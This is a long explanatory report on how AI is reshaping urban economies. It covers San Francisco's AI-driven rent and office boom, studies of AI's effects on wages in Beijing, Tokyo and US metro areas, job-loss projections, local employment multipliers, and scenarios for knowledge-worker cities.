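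Some of the employees' gains then go to landowners. If a one-bedroom flat now rents for $4,000 a month after a 25 percent rise, it rented for about $3,200 a year ago. A new tenant pays about $9,600 a year more, whether she is an engineer who has just had a $50,000 raise or a nurse who has had none. The owner of a median-priced house has gained about $540,000 on paper in one year, if the October prices are a fair guide.

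Office rent often goes to owners outside the city. Anthropic rents its current headquarters from Heitman, a Chicago firm, and will move into a building partly owned by Blackstone, a New York investment company.

The city government collects business and property taxes, but California limits property taxes. Under Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, the taxable value of a property can rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the property changes hands or someone builds on it. A family that stays in its house pays tax on very little of that $540,000. The state gains more because it heavily taxes high salaries and profits from selling shares.

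Revenue from offices also gives the city a reason to favour them over homes. Brinklow describes a downtown site where one developer planned a mix of homes and offices but ran out of money in 2020. The new owners plan a tower with only offices. If this happens often, the boom will reduce the number of new homes built as well as raise demand for existing ones.

### Buildings full of computers

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, take a large part of the industry's spending to smaller places. OpenAI and its partners put one of the largest in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000 people. These buildings need cheap land and a lot of electricity, and they can be hundreds of miles from the engineers who use them.

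Data centres need very few people once they are running. Virginia has more of them than any other state. Its legislative research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and employs up to 1,500 people at its peak. At 200 square feet per person, an office of the same size would hold 1,250 people.

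A county can still raise substantial revenue by taxing a data centre's building and equipment. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data centre industries, data centres' share of local revenue ranged from under 1 percent to 31 percent. But states often give up sales tax to attract these projects, and other electricity customers may have to help pay for new power lines.

Data centres spread the industry's capital but do little to spread its jobs. Engineers gain nothing by living near the computers they use, so building more data centres in the countryside gives them no reason to leave San Francisco. Northern Virginia has an enormous number of data centres, and its demand for AI offices has grown quickly, but Moreira attributes that demand to federal contracts.

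### Is it only a boom?

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Most of the rent and house-price figures above date from before the fall or its first weeks, so they can't show its effect. Kaufman sees a particular danger in loans backed by private shares. If AI companies lose value, borrowers become poorer just as their collateral shrinks, and some may have to sell their homes.

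San Francisco has had tech booms before. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s ended in 2000 and 2001, when thousands of companies failed. The growth of the 2010s ended with remote work and then, after 2022, with layoffs at companies that had hired ahead of their revenue. Each time, tenants with too much space tried to sublet it, and office vacancy rose sharply.

Moreira expects a fall in investment to do less damage this time, because the biggest AI companies' revenue is growing faster and from a higher base than their predecessors' did. Anthropic's 13-year lease on its new headquarters offers some support for this view, but it commits the company only to paying rent, not to filling the building. Demand for offices in San Francisco had also cooled before the shares fell. VTS's *Tech Demand Broadens Across Major Office Markets* (2026) reports that in the second quarter New York passed San Francisco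 as the country's strongest office market, and technology companies' demand outside San Francisco grew by 19 percent.

A city can have a lasting pull as well as a boom, though. The fall in share prices could halve the size of the AI industry without changing San Francisco's share of it. The better test of lasting pull is where companies go when they have a choice. After both earlier crashes, a large part of the next generation of technology companies started in the Bay Area again, which suggests that its pool of engineers and investors outlasts any one group of employers. As happened in Detroit, this advantage can end when growth moves to other fields.

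In the 2010s, technology companies' office growth started in San Francisco and spread to New York by 2013 and Seattle by 2016. Moreira thinks that high rents and a shortage of engineers could push AI companies outward in the same way. AI companies' demand for office space in Seattle has already risen by 390 percent in a year, though it is still only about a sixteenth of San Francisco's. In January, Anthropic was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). So far the industry is mostly spreading from one superstar city to others, which would weaken San Francisco's hold on AI but not the pull of large cities.

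The cluster will probably survive a fall in share prices, since the engineers will still be there and rents will be lower. Recent house prices are much less secure, because they depend on the wealth of people at a few companies.

### What could spread the gains

Building more homes in productive cities would help more people afford to move there. The economists Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag made the best-known case for this in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (2017). For about a century, incomes in poor American states caught up with those in rich ones, partly because workers moved to where pay was higher. That migration slowed sharply after 1980.

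Ganong and Shoag trace much of the change to rules that limit building, which they measured by counting how often state appeals courts mentioned land use in their decisions. Incomes kept converging among states with few such cases but mostly stopped among states with many. They also found that in 1960, after paying for housing, both a lawyer and a janitor would have been better off in the New York area than in the Deep South. By 2010, the lawyer still would have been, but the janitor's higher pay no longer covered the higher cost of housing. States with more court cases may differ in other ways, but the result fits Autor's evidence that workers without degrees gain much less from cities than they used to.

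San Francisco has begun to change its housing rules. Mayor Lurie signed the Family Zoning plan, which allows taller buildings in the city's western and northern neighbourhoods. He followed it with further legislation, described in the San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lurie Signs Legislation to Boost Housing Production*, and an October law to speed up approvals. Campaigners for more housing say these laws don't go far enough. The main objection to relying on new homes is that they take too long to build. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, and a block of flats can take longer than that to plan and build. Tenants who face eviction this winter need some other protection, such as the measures in the rent emergency, though those measures don't add homes.

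More housing would also let San Francisco's cluster grow, but it wouldn't help other cities build AI industries of their own. For places with some strength in research, Brookings recommends investing in regional clusters, affordable computing power and technical education. This would give more people a chance to work on AI without moving to California, and it might develop talent that the country now wastes. But researchers may be more productive together. In the model by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, the most efficient arrangement has skilled workers even more concentrated than they are now. A government that spread the same researchers over twenty cities could create twenty weak clusters and reduce the total amount of research. Spending money to train new researchers, without luring existing ones away, avoids much of this problem.

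Most places will never make AI, but their firms can use it. Brookings suggests teaching people the basics of AI and showing firms how it can help with routine tasks in the weaker tiers of its ranking. Much of this adoption may happen anyway, since differences between states in the use of Claude have been shrinking without any such programme. Governments could end up paying for subscriptions that firms would have bought themselves. It would do more good to help small firms fit AI to their own work, where they are furthest behind, because that takes expertise they can't easily hire locally.

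These policies do little for people who lose out while landowners and shareholders gain, but taxes and transfers can help them. San Francisco plans to spend $27 million, or roughly $41,500 per household, to keep about 650 very poor households in their homes when federal rent support ends. This will help those families a great deal, but homes are so scarce that each flat they keep is unavailable to another household.

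Raising the money locally is also difficult, because much of the gain belongs to shareholders elsewhere and high earners can move to states with lower taxes. The federal government can tax both groups wherever they live. Land is the only source of gain that can't leave San Francisco, and a tax on its value would not discourage anyone from building. The main objection comes from homeowners whose houses have risen in value but whose incomes have not risen. Their resistance to rising tax bills produced Proposition 13, which a city can't override.

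## Do local wages and jobs show an effect yet?

San Francisco's rents have risen largely because of the people who make AI. AI may also have changed how much a large city adds to other workers' pay. The most direct evidence would be a change in the city-size elasticity since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but no published study appears to have measured one. Researchers have instead studied how pay and jobs vary with AI exposure in Beijing, Tokyo and the United States.

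### A test with young workers

Even a clear change in the elasticity would be hard to interpret, because remote work and immigration can also change it. Goff suggests that economists ask more narrowly whether the big-city premium is smaller in industries with more AI exposure, particularly for young workers.

Earlier research found that young workers gain most from being in a large city. Goff cites a 2006 study that attributes this to better matching between workers and jobs, and a 2002 study that attributes it to knowledge spillovers, meaning what workers learn from people nearby. If AI replaces some of that learning, the extra pay that young workers earn in large cities should shrink before older workers' does, because someone like a 50-year-old partner at a London firm did that learning decades ago. New recruits' pay also responds faster to current conditions.

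The test has to compare two dates. Exposed industries employ many graduates, who already gained more from cities than other workers did, so a single year's data would make AI look good for cities whatever it had done. The quantity to measure, among young workers, is

AI's effect = change in g for exposed jobs − change in g for other jobs

Suppose g falls from 0.07 to 0.05 in exposed jobs and from 0.04 to 0.035 in other jobs. The premium in a city ten times the size of another then falls from about 17 to 12 percent in exposed jobs and from about 10 to 8 percent in other jobs. The extra fall of 0.015 in g for exposed jobs would be evidence that AI is weakening the city's pull.

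It would be weaker evidence that AI had replaced learning. Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman (2025), in *There's Nothing in the Air*, used French administrative records to ask why wages grow faster in bigger cities. About 80 percent of the difference disappeared once they accounted for which firms and co-workers people had. Among people who stayed in the same job, 94 percent disappeared, and what remained was indistinguishable from zero. Workers in large cities also changed jobs more often, which helped them move up. The young could therefore lose much of their premium just because employers were hiring less, even if they were learning as much as before. (Accounting for co-workers may also remove some real learning, since co-workers are the people one learns from.)

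Moving can also hide an effect on pay. As in the two-city model, if large cities became less useful to young workers, those workers could leave until the premium returned to its old level. Researchers therefore need to count young workers as well as compare their pay.

Goff knew of nobody who had run this test, and no published study appears to have done so since.

### Beijing's exposed neighbourhoods

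The most detailed local study, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, looks at pay and skills together. Researchers at Tsinghua University collected nearly 5 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and matched each to one of 1,605 standard occupations. Five language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, each rated every occupation's exposure to generative AI five times, and the researchers averaged the 25 ratings. They combined the scores of the jobs advertised in each neighbourhood into an exposure index, which was highest in the technology district of Zhongguancun, on Financial Street and in the central business district.

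To estimate AI's effect on pay, they compared 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after ChatGPT's release:

ln(posted pay) = β × (exposure in 2018 × after 2022) + neighbourhood effects + year effects + controls

The neighbourhood effects remove lasting differences between neighbourhoods, and the year effects remove anything that changed pay across the whole city. Exposure is measured in 2018, so reactions to ChatGPT could not have influenced it.

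The estimated β of −0.151 means that a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed than another had posted pay about 14 percent lower in 2023 and 2024 than it would have had otherwise. For example, employers who would have offered 14,000 yuan a month offered about 12,000. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 25 percent. The drop was about 17.5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, though the 2024 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, only two shuffles produced a more extreme result.

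However, skilled jobs stayed in these neighbourhoods, and their share of local advertisements rose. Exposed work remained concentrated in the centre. It also grew in the official sub-centre that Beijing is building, but hardly at all in the outer suburbs.

| | Pay in exposed places | Skilled share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| If AI weakens the pull | falls | falls |
| If AI strengthens the pull | rises | rises |
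| Beijing's exposed neighbourhoods | fell | rose |

The researchers call this combination a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI lets less skilled people do work that used to require expertise, while educated workers keep crowding into the same districts to compete for the work that remains. The idea is plausible, but their tests are inconclusive. The drop in pay was larger where education levels or competition for jobs had been higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. A separate set of regressions appears to support both explanations strongly, but its coefficients imply that posted pay rises more than fivefold when a neighbourhood's education level rises by one standard deviation, so something must be wrong with the units.

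The rising skilled share could also have a simpler explanation. The researchers measured skill by the education that employers asked for, not by who moved in or got the job. In a weak job market, an employer can demand a master's degree for work that used to require a bachelor's, and pay less for it. The measured share would then rise even if the neighbourhood attracted nobody new.

Posted pay is an imperfect guide to earnings too. It covers only vacancies, so a company could cut pay for new hires without changing what its existing staff earn. The neighbourhood average also falls if employers advertise fewer of their best-paid jobs, even if every remaining job pays the same as before.

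The timing also casts doubt on whether AI was the cause. Posted pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and the skilled share began to climb at about the same time. Chinese regulators started a crackdown on technology companies that year, the pandemic was disrupting business, and a property slump followed. The researchers controlled for all three using each neighbourhood's mix of industries in 2018, and the estimate barely changed. But their control for the crackdown is just the share of jobs in software and information technology, so it can't distinguish neighbourhoods where regulators punished the main employer from those where they didn't. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it is odd that the largest drop came in the first year.

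A second method, based on the industries each neighbourhood had in 2018, estimated a much bigger drop in pay. It failed a check of whether more and less exposed neighbourhoods had been following similar trends before 2023, and the researchers advise caution about the size of the drop.

Even if AI caused the drop, the study could not show whether Beijing had gained or lost ground against other Chinese cities, because its year effects remove any change that Beijing's neighbourhoods had in common. A comparison between cities would need to measure that shared change. The results are best read as a warning that highly exposed districts can keep their skilled jobs while the pay on offer gets worse.

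### Tokyo before chatbots

In *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, Kikuchi (2025) concludes more confidently that AI concentrates economic activity. The paper estimates what happened in Tokyo's 23 central wards between 2000 and 2023, and simulates what could happen by 2050.

The estimates cover six industries. Kikuchi measured AI adoption with patents, job advertisements, surveys and investment, then used five statistical methods to compare wards and industries that adopted AI at different times. Adoption raised an index of concentration by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the method. The paper's abstract gives 4.2 to 5.2, which leaves out the two lowest results. The increase was 8.4 points in the industries Kikuchi considers most ready for AI, such as finance and information technology. In the least ready industries, it was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

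Only the last of the 24 years came after ChatGPT's release, so the estimates almost entirely reflect older kinds of AI. Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen found that such AI spread more slowly far from American research centres. It may well have favoured central Tokyo in ways that a chatbot subscription would not.

AI's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that makes central wards attractive. One of the five methods uses earlier digital infrastructure to predict where firms adopted AI. But fast connections attract offices whether or not the tenants use AI, so this method's estimate of AI's effect could include the effect of good broadband. The breakdown by industry has a more basic problem, because the group least ready for AI includes hospitality and transport, which are not among the six industries in Kikuchi's description of the data.

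The claim that aggressive AI adoption could offset 60 to 80 percent of the productivity decline from an ageing population comes from Kikuchi's simulations of 27 scenarios, which vary birth rates, AI adoption and economic crises. By 2050, concentration in central Tokyo falls by 25 percent in the pessimistic scenario and rises by 19 percent in the optimistic one. These scenarios project the model's assumptions into the future, so they add no evidence about what AI has done. Like the Beijing study, Kikuchi's work compares parts of one city, so it doesn't show how the whole city is doing relative to others. Firms might concentrate in Shibuya while Tokyo as a whole declined relative to Osaka, or the reverse.

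### More output without many more jobs

Comparisons between American cities give more direct evidence. Oxford Economics' *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros* reports that New York, San Francisco and Seattle lead in output growth, but that their job growth has not kept up. The top six metropolitan areas now produce more than half of the country's technology services.

This could happen because companies in these cities make AI or because other local firms use it. Suppose a city has a million jobs and $300 billion of annual output. If an AI company there adds 5,000 staff and $15 billion of output, the city's output rises by 5 percent and its jobs by 0.5 percent. Nobody else has become more productive, and most of the company's customers may be elsewhere. But the same figures could arise if thousands of banks, law firms and design agencies got more done with roughly the same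 number of people.

Only widespread use of AI would tell us much about the pull of cities in general. Such use should raise output in many industries, and in places such as Denver and Phoenix, where an unusually large share of businesses use AI. Oxford Economics' public summary does not separate the effects of using AI from those of producing it, but its evidence mostly concerns technology and professional services. In San Francisco, AI production probably accounts for much of the pattern, along with layoffs at older technology companies, which can raise output per worker even without AI. New York is harder to judge because its many banks and law firms are natural users of AI. The summary also names Madison and Boulder, two university cities of modest size, as strong performers, which suggests that local skills and industries matter more than size.

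Oxford Economics also thinks that immigration and demographic change have affected local job markets more than AI has in the short term. Unemployment figures show no obvious split between places more and less exposed to AI. In the year to June 2026, unemployment fell in 27 large metropolitan areas and rose in 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026). These rates can miss some of the effect, though, because a graduate who fails to find work in Seattle and moves home no longer counts as unemployed there.

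House prices also suggest that making AI has mattered more than using it. The property company Redfin found that prices in the Bay Area's most expensive neighbourhoods had risen faster than in the rest of the region since ChatGPT's release. The opposite happened in New York, where prices rose 4.7 percent in luxury areas between 2023 and 2025 but 24.9 percent in the most affordable ones, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT boom fuels a luxury housing frenzy in Bay Area*. If using AI were making highly paid professionals everywhere much richer, Manhattan's lawyers and bankers should have pushed luxury prices up faster there too. Many other things affect house prices, and Fortune (2026) notes that Redfin's report does not treat the link with AI as strictly causal.

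Some studies compare many local labour markets at once, which a test of the elasticity would also have to do. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* examined American commuting zones from 2000 to 2020 and found that employment did worse in those more exposed to AI. It measured exposure by the growth of AI-related professions, and its data end two years before ChatGPT's release.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe their 120 regions as an "illustrative calibration" of a method, not as observations of real places. In their tables, AI exposure raises wages somewhat more in urban regions than in rural ones, but this result is not evidence about any actual labour market.

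### What national pay data can add

There is far more data on how AI affects workers across the United States as a whole. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations in office-based industries before and after ChatGPT. They found that by 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen 4.9 percent relative to pay in the least exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Advertised pay had fallen 8.7 percent by 2026. Starting pay fell about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions was not statistically significant.

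Junior pay also fell for people over 40 in junior positions, so Goff's test should separate workers by seniority as well as by age. A 45-year-old in her first programming job may have as much to learn from colleagues as a new graduate.

In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually take. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

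The big-city pay premium would shrink only if pay fell further in large cities than in small ones, so these losses don't show that cities matter less.

The Dallas Fed found that average weekly pay had risen 8.5 percent in the most AI-exposed industries since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, according to the Dallas Express. In computer systems design, it had risen 16.7 percent. This finding and that of Azar and colleagues could both be right. An industry's average pay rises when it hires fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. If a firm with eight senior staff on $150,000 and four juniors on $75,000 cuts the number of juniors to two, its average pay rises from $125,000 to $135,000. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same industry, so an industry-wide pay rise would not appear in their results.

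The Dallas Fed's explanation is that AI can supply textbook knowledge but not what people learn on the job, which makes experience more valuable. If that is right, young people have more reason to work where they learn fastest. This could strengthen the pull of large cities for those who can get a first job there.

AI is also only one of several possible causes of young workers' weaker job prospects. The main finding of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), stated in its title, is a problem for any study that treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the start of AI's effects. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest part of the decline in young people's prospects between 2023 and 2025 to a general fall in vacancies, and a meaningful part to demand for AI-related jobs. Studies also disagree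 about the size of the problem. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and another that found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations.

Remote work is the hardest of these causes to separate from AI in a study of cities, because many of the jobs people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Three economists cited in Fox 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* argue that employers avoid hiring novices onto scattered teams because novices are hard to train remotely. Liu and Su found that the urban wage premium had already shrunk for highly skilled workers after 2020. Researchers who ignored remote work could easily attribute that decline to AI.

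Azar and colleagues do control for remote work, using the share of an occupation's job advertisements that mention it. They also follow 1.7 million combinations of employer, occupation and metropolitan area from 2018 to 2026, which is enough detail for something close to Goff's test. Their main results can't be used to answer his question, because they adjust for everything that changes pay across a whole metropolitan area in a given year. Even with that adjustment, they could test whether exposed junior workers' pay fell more in New York than in Boise.

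To find out whether the pay premium in large cities has shrunk, researchers would have to use advertised pay. Their current figures for starting pay come from a data company that estimates many of them partly from the job's location, so the figures may include a premium for New York even if employers have stopped paying it. Researchers would also have to allow for fewer job changes, since moves directly from one employer to another fell by 29 percent in jobs highly exposed to AI relative to the least exposed jobs. French evidence suggests that this drop alone could shrink the premium for young workers in large cities, even if they still learned as much there as before.

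## What happens to knowledge cities if AI does most of their work?

Nearly all the evidence on local pay and jobs comes from years when AI could do only part of an office worker's job, and most forecasts assume AI will remain limited in this way. Goff leaves out the possibility that AI replaces human labour entirely. The case for concentration depends on employers continuing to compete for skilled people. If AI could do most of what analysts, lawyers and programmers do, a city's large pool of them would be worth much less to employers, however productive those workers made one another.

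In March 2026 Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, asked whether America's "wired belts", the places that depend on computer-based work, could become new rust belts. The original Rust Belt is the part of the Midwest and Northeast that lost much of its factory work in the late twentieth century.

### From exposure to job loss

Digital Planet's central estimate is that AI puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, about 6 percent of the 151 million jobs it covers. The range is 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI. The central estimate implies a loss of about $757 billion a year in pay. (Fortune (2026) paired the 9.3 million jobs with a loss of $200 billion, which is the low end of the range.)

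San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco lose the largest shares of their jobs, and university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor also rank high. Bhaskar Chakravorti, one of the researchers, told Fortune that 14 knowledge-driven metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing places. New York loses the most jobs, more than 600,000, but that is under 7 percent of its roughly 9 million jobs, barely above the national average.

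This ranking looks much like the exposure maps because it also depends on which occupations a place has. What's new is the step from exposure to job loss. Digital Planet starts with records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which indicate the kinds of work that AI already automates most. It assumes that AI has automated a quarter of the most affected tasks so far, and scales the figures for other tasks to match. Then it moves every task forward along the same S-shaped curve:

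Future odds = current odds × e^5

The odds are the automated share of a task divided by the share people still do. Multiplying them by e^5, or about 148, raises a task that is 1 percent automated today to 60 percent, and one that is 25 percent automated to 98 percent.

The last step uses a relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson found between changes in an occupation's tasks and changes in its employment over recent decades. Losing tasks reduces the demand for workers and changes how much expertise the remaining work requires. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the rest of the job is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so employment falls further. If AI takes over the hardest parts, more people qualify, which offsets some of the loss. Digital Planet then reduces the predicted losses in physical jobs.

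The results depend heavily on the 5 in the formula, which the researchers chose. If they had used 3, a task that is 1 percent automated today would reach only 17 percent. They also have no rule for converting steps along the curve into years, so their horizon of two to five years is a judgement.

The index leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, which makes the losses look larger. But it also leaves out the business that shops and restaurants would lose when office workers lose their pay. Digital Planet calls its findings "scenario-based rather than deterministic", and they are best read as a guide to which places have the most at stake.

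### Anthropic's scenarios for pay

A loss of 6 percent of jobs is also far from AI doing most of a city's work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers who work for or with Anthropic, comes closer to that case. Its model divides American workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62 percent of the total, have managerial, professional, sales or office jobs. The rest do work that AI doesn't directly affect in the model, such as construction.

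| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI (%) | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI (%) | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 (%) | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers (%) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's knowledge work by 2030. Other workers' pay rises because the model treats different kinds of work as complements. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) gives construction as an example. If AI produces designs and permits faster, developers start more projects and need more builders.

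The model has no cities or regions, though Korinek and colleagues suggest adding regional differences in a future version. Their national figures still allow a rough calculation of how AI could affect different places. In the extreme scenario, the total pay of knowledge workers falls by 31 percent, and the paper's other figures imply that everyone else's total pay rises by about 52 percent. The calculation assumes that knowledge workers receive 75 percent of all pay in a hypothetical city and 45 percent in a hypothetical town, that the national changes apply equally everywhere, and that nobody moves. Total pay would then fall by about 10 percent in the city and rise by about 15 percent in the town. In the substantial scenario, it would fall by less than 1 percent in the city and rise by about 4 percent in the town.

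This would reverse the pattern of the past 40 years, in which graduates kept their urban wage premium while other workers lost most of theirs. However, Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed the work doubted that the jobs most affected by AI would shrink at all. The gains for other workers are also uncertain. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but 9.2 percent lower if the economy is much slower to add capital such as machines and buildings.

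The small effects on jobs so far are weak evidence about which of the three scenarios is right, because the scenarios barely differ until after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

### How lost office jobs spread

A city earns its income by selling goods and services to people elsewhere. When a New York advertising agency works for a client in Ohio, its staff spend part of the fee on haircuts, restaurant meals and dentists in New York. If the agency closes, some hairdressers and waiters lose their jobs too.

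The economist Enrico Moretti estimated from American census data for 1980 to 2000 that each new job in industries that sell outside the city led to 1.59 jobs in local services (Moretti and Thulin, 2012, *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*). This number, called the local multiplier, was 2.5 for skilled jobs and 4.9 for high-tech jobs, probably because better-paid people spend more on local services. But the estimate for skilled jobs has a standard error of 1.54, so the true figure could be close to zero.

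Later estimates vary widely. *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (Van Dijk, 2017) found 1.6 to 1.7 local jobs for each job in a business that sells outside the city, and 2.0 to 2.3 for each high-wage job of this kind. A research summary by What Works Growth gives averages of 2.5 for high-skilled jobs and 1.9 for tech jobs. Some newer American estimates for the average job are as low as 0.5, and Moretti and Thulin found about the same in Sweden. *Local High-Tech Job Multipliers in Europe* reports up to five for high-skilled jobs.

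Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 jobs at firms that sell outside a city, and the city has a million jobs in all.

| Multiplier | Local service jobs lost | Total jobs lost | Share of the city's jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 25,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 |

The higher multiplier more than doubles the damage. Neither multiplier applies to all 600,000 jobs that Digital Planet expects New York to lose, because many of those jobs serve local people. If AI replaces a family lawyer in Queens, her clients save the fee and can spend it at other local businesses.

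The multipliers also may not apply to office jobs that AI eliminates. Moretti's main estimate is for manufacturing jobs, and researchers usually use multipliers to describe the benefit of attracting an employer, so applying them to losses is an inference. *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* finds that the effect disappears where workers rarely move between regions. In such places, a loss of business may reduce local pay more than it reduces jobs. But the Upjohn Institute's *What are realistic job multipliers?* reports that high-tech multipliers are higher only in places that already have a high-tech cluster. This suggests that San Francisco and San Jose could lose more local jobs for each engineer laid off than most cities would.

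The biggest difference between a factory closing and AI replacing knowledge workers may be that the city can keep the revenue in the second case. When a factory closes, the city loses both its wages and its sales. If a law firm replaces half its associates with AI and keeps its clients, the fees still come to the city, but more of them go to the partners. Local businesses would then lose less than the multiplier predicts, if the partners live and spend the money nearby. If the clients drop the firm and use AI themselves, the city loses the fees as well.

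### House prices fall before people leave

Most people who lose their jobs don't leave immediately, and cheaper housing gives them a reason to stay. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, start from the usual condition for spatial equilibrium:

Wages + value of amenities − housing costs = what the same person could get elsewhere

Suppose an analyst earns $90,000 a year, pays $30,000 for housing and values the city's amenities at $5,000, so living there is worth $65,000 a year to her. She could do equally well elsewhere. If her pay falls to $80,000 and nothing changes elsewhere, she will leave unless her housing costs fall to $20,000. Her landlord may well accept the lower rent, because the building already exists and an empty flat earns no rent.

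Builders can put up homes quickly when a city grows, but the homes stand for decades after demand has gone. Glaeser and Gyourko therefore expected growth to change population more than prices, and decline to change prices more than population. In their study of 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000, each additional 1 percent of population lost in a decade went with a further 1.8 percent fall in real house prices, while each additional 1 percent gained went with a rise of only 0.23 percent. These are correlations, but they fit the theory well.

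Decline also lasted longer than growth. If a city's population fell 1 percent more than another's in one decade, it typically fell 1 percent more in the next decade too. For growing cities, less than half of the difference persisted into the next decade. In Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, at least two thirds of single-family homes were worth less than they would have cost to build. Nobody replaces such houses when they wear out, so the city keeps shrinking for decades.

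Cheap housing also changes who lives in a declining city. In Glaeser and Gyourko's model, skilled people leave because they value a strong job market and good amenities most, and people with weaker ties to work move into the empty homes. Consistent with the model, shrinking cities that lost people faster also lost graduates faster.

In San Francisco, by contrast, most of the price of a house is the price of scarce land. At half of October's median price of $2.39 million, a house would probably still be worth more than it cost to build, so prices could fall that far without owners ceasing to maintain and replace homes. The city's population might not fall at all, because many people who can't afford to live there today would move in, much as commuters replace remote workers in Bick and colleagues' model.

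Homeowners would lose a great deal of wealth, and city governments that rely on property and business taxes would lose revenue. *AI May Dramatically Disrupt The American City. Are Urban Planners Ready?* (Adler, 2026) warns of empty downtowns, underemployed residents, and city governments that have to give developers more say to get anything built. This scenario is conjecture, but the empty offices after 2020 show that a downtown can lose much of its business while most of the region's residents stay.

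### What could still hold people in cities

Many people like living in big cities for reasons other than work, as Card and colleagues inferred from what residents pay for housing. If big-city jobs stopped paying more, the friends, theatres and restaurants would still attract people, and lower rents would let more people enjoy them. But restaurants need customers with money, so a city whose residents had lost much of their income would also lose some of what made it pleasant.

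How the government distributes income support could matter as much to cities as how much it spends. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore knowledge workers' income to what it would have been without AI. If the government replaced part of each person's former salary, displaced New Yorkers could afford to stay in New York. If it paid everyone the same amount, the money would buy much more in Toledo, and many people would have a reason to leave expensive cities. Neither policy exists on that scale, so this too is conjecture.

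Care and other in-person work should survive longer than office work. Digital Planet estimates that 3.6 percent of health care jobs are at risk, and only 0.6 percent of jobs in hotels and restaurants. But these jobs mostly go where people already live, so a nurse can find work in Bakersfield as well as in Boston. Large teaching hospitals are an exception because they treat patients from far away. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots, which could eventually replace some in-person workers too.

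Some cities can rely more on government, because politicians rather than markets decide where its offices go. Agencies will probably stay in Washington even if they could operate more cheaply elsewhere, but they may need fewer people. Digital Planet estimates that 7.8 percent of government jobs are at risk, more than the average for all jobs. In the District of Columbia, it estimates that 11.3 percent of all jobs are at risk, more than in any state. Government jobs also do less for the rest of a local economy. What Works Growth reports an average of only 0.25 additional private jobs for each additional public job.

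In the extreme scenario, much would depend on where the owners of capital live. Their income would be 81 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income would barely change. If they chose Manhattan, they would support its restaurants, private schools and galleries even if its offices were half empty. The city would then have more rich households and service workers, and fewer salaried professionals. But shareholders can live anywhere, and when remote work gave many high earners the same freedom, more people moved out of expensive metropolitan areas than into them.

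### Easier travel

New kinds of transport could also make cities more attractive. Glaeser (2026), in *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density*, argues that self-driving cars are more likely to favour density than to reduce it, as long as they don't increase traffic too much. However, they might also make long commutes less tiresome and so spread cities out, as cars helped to do in the twentieth century.

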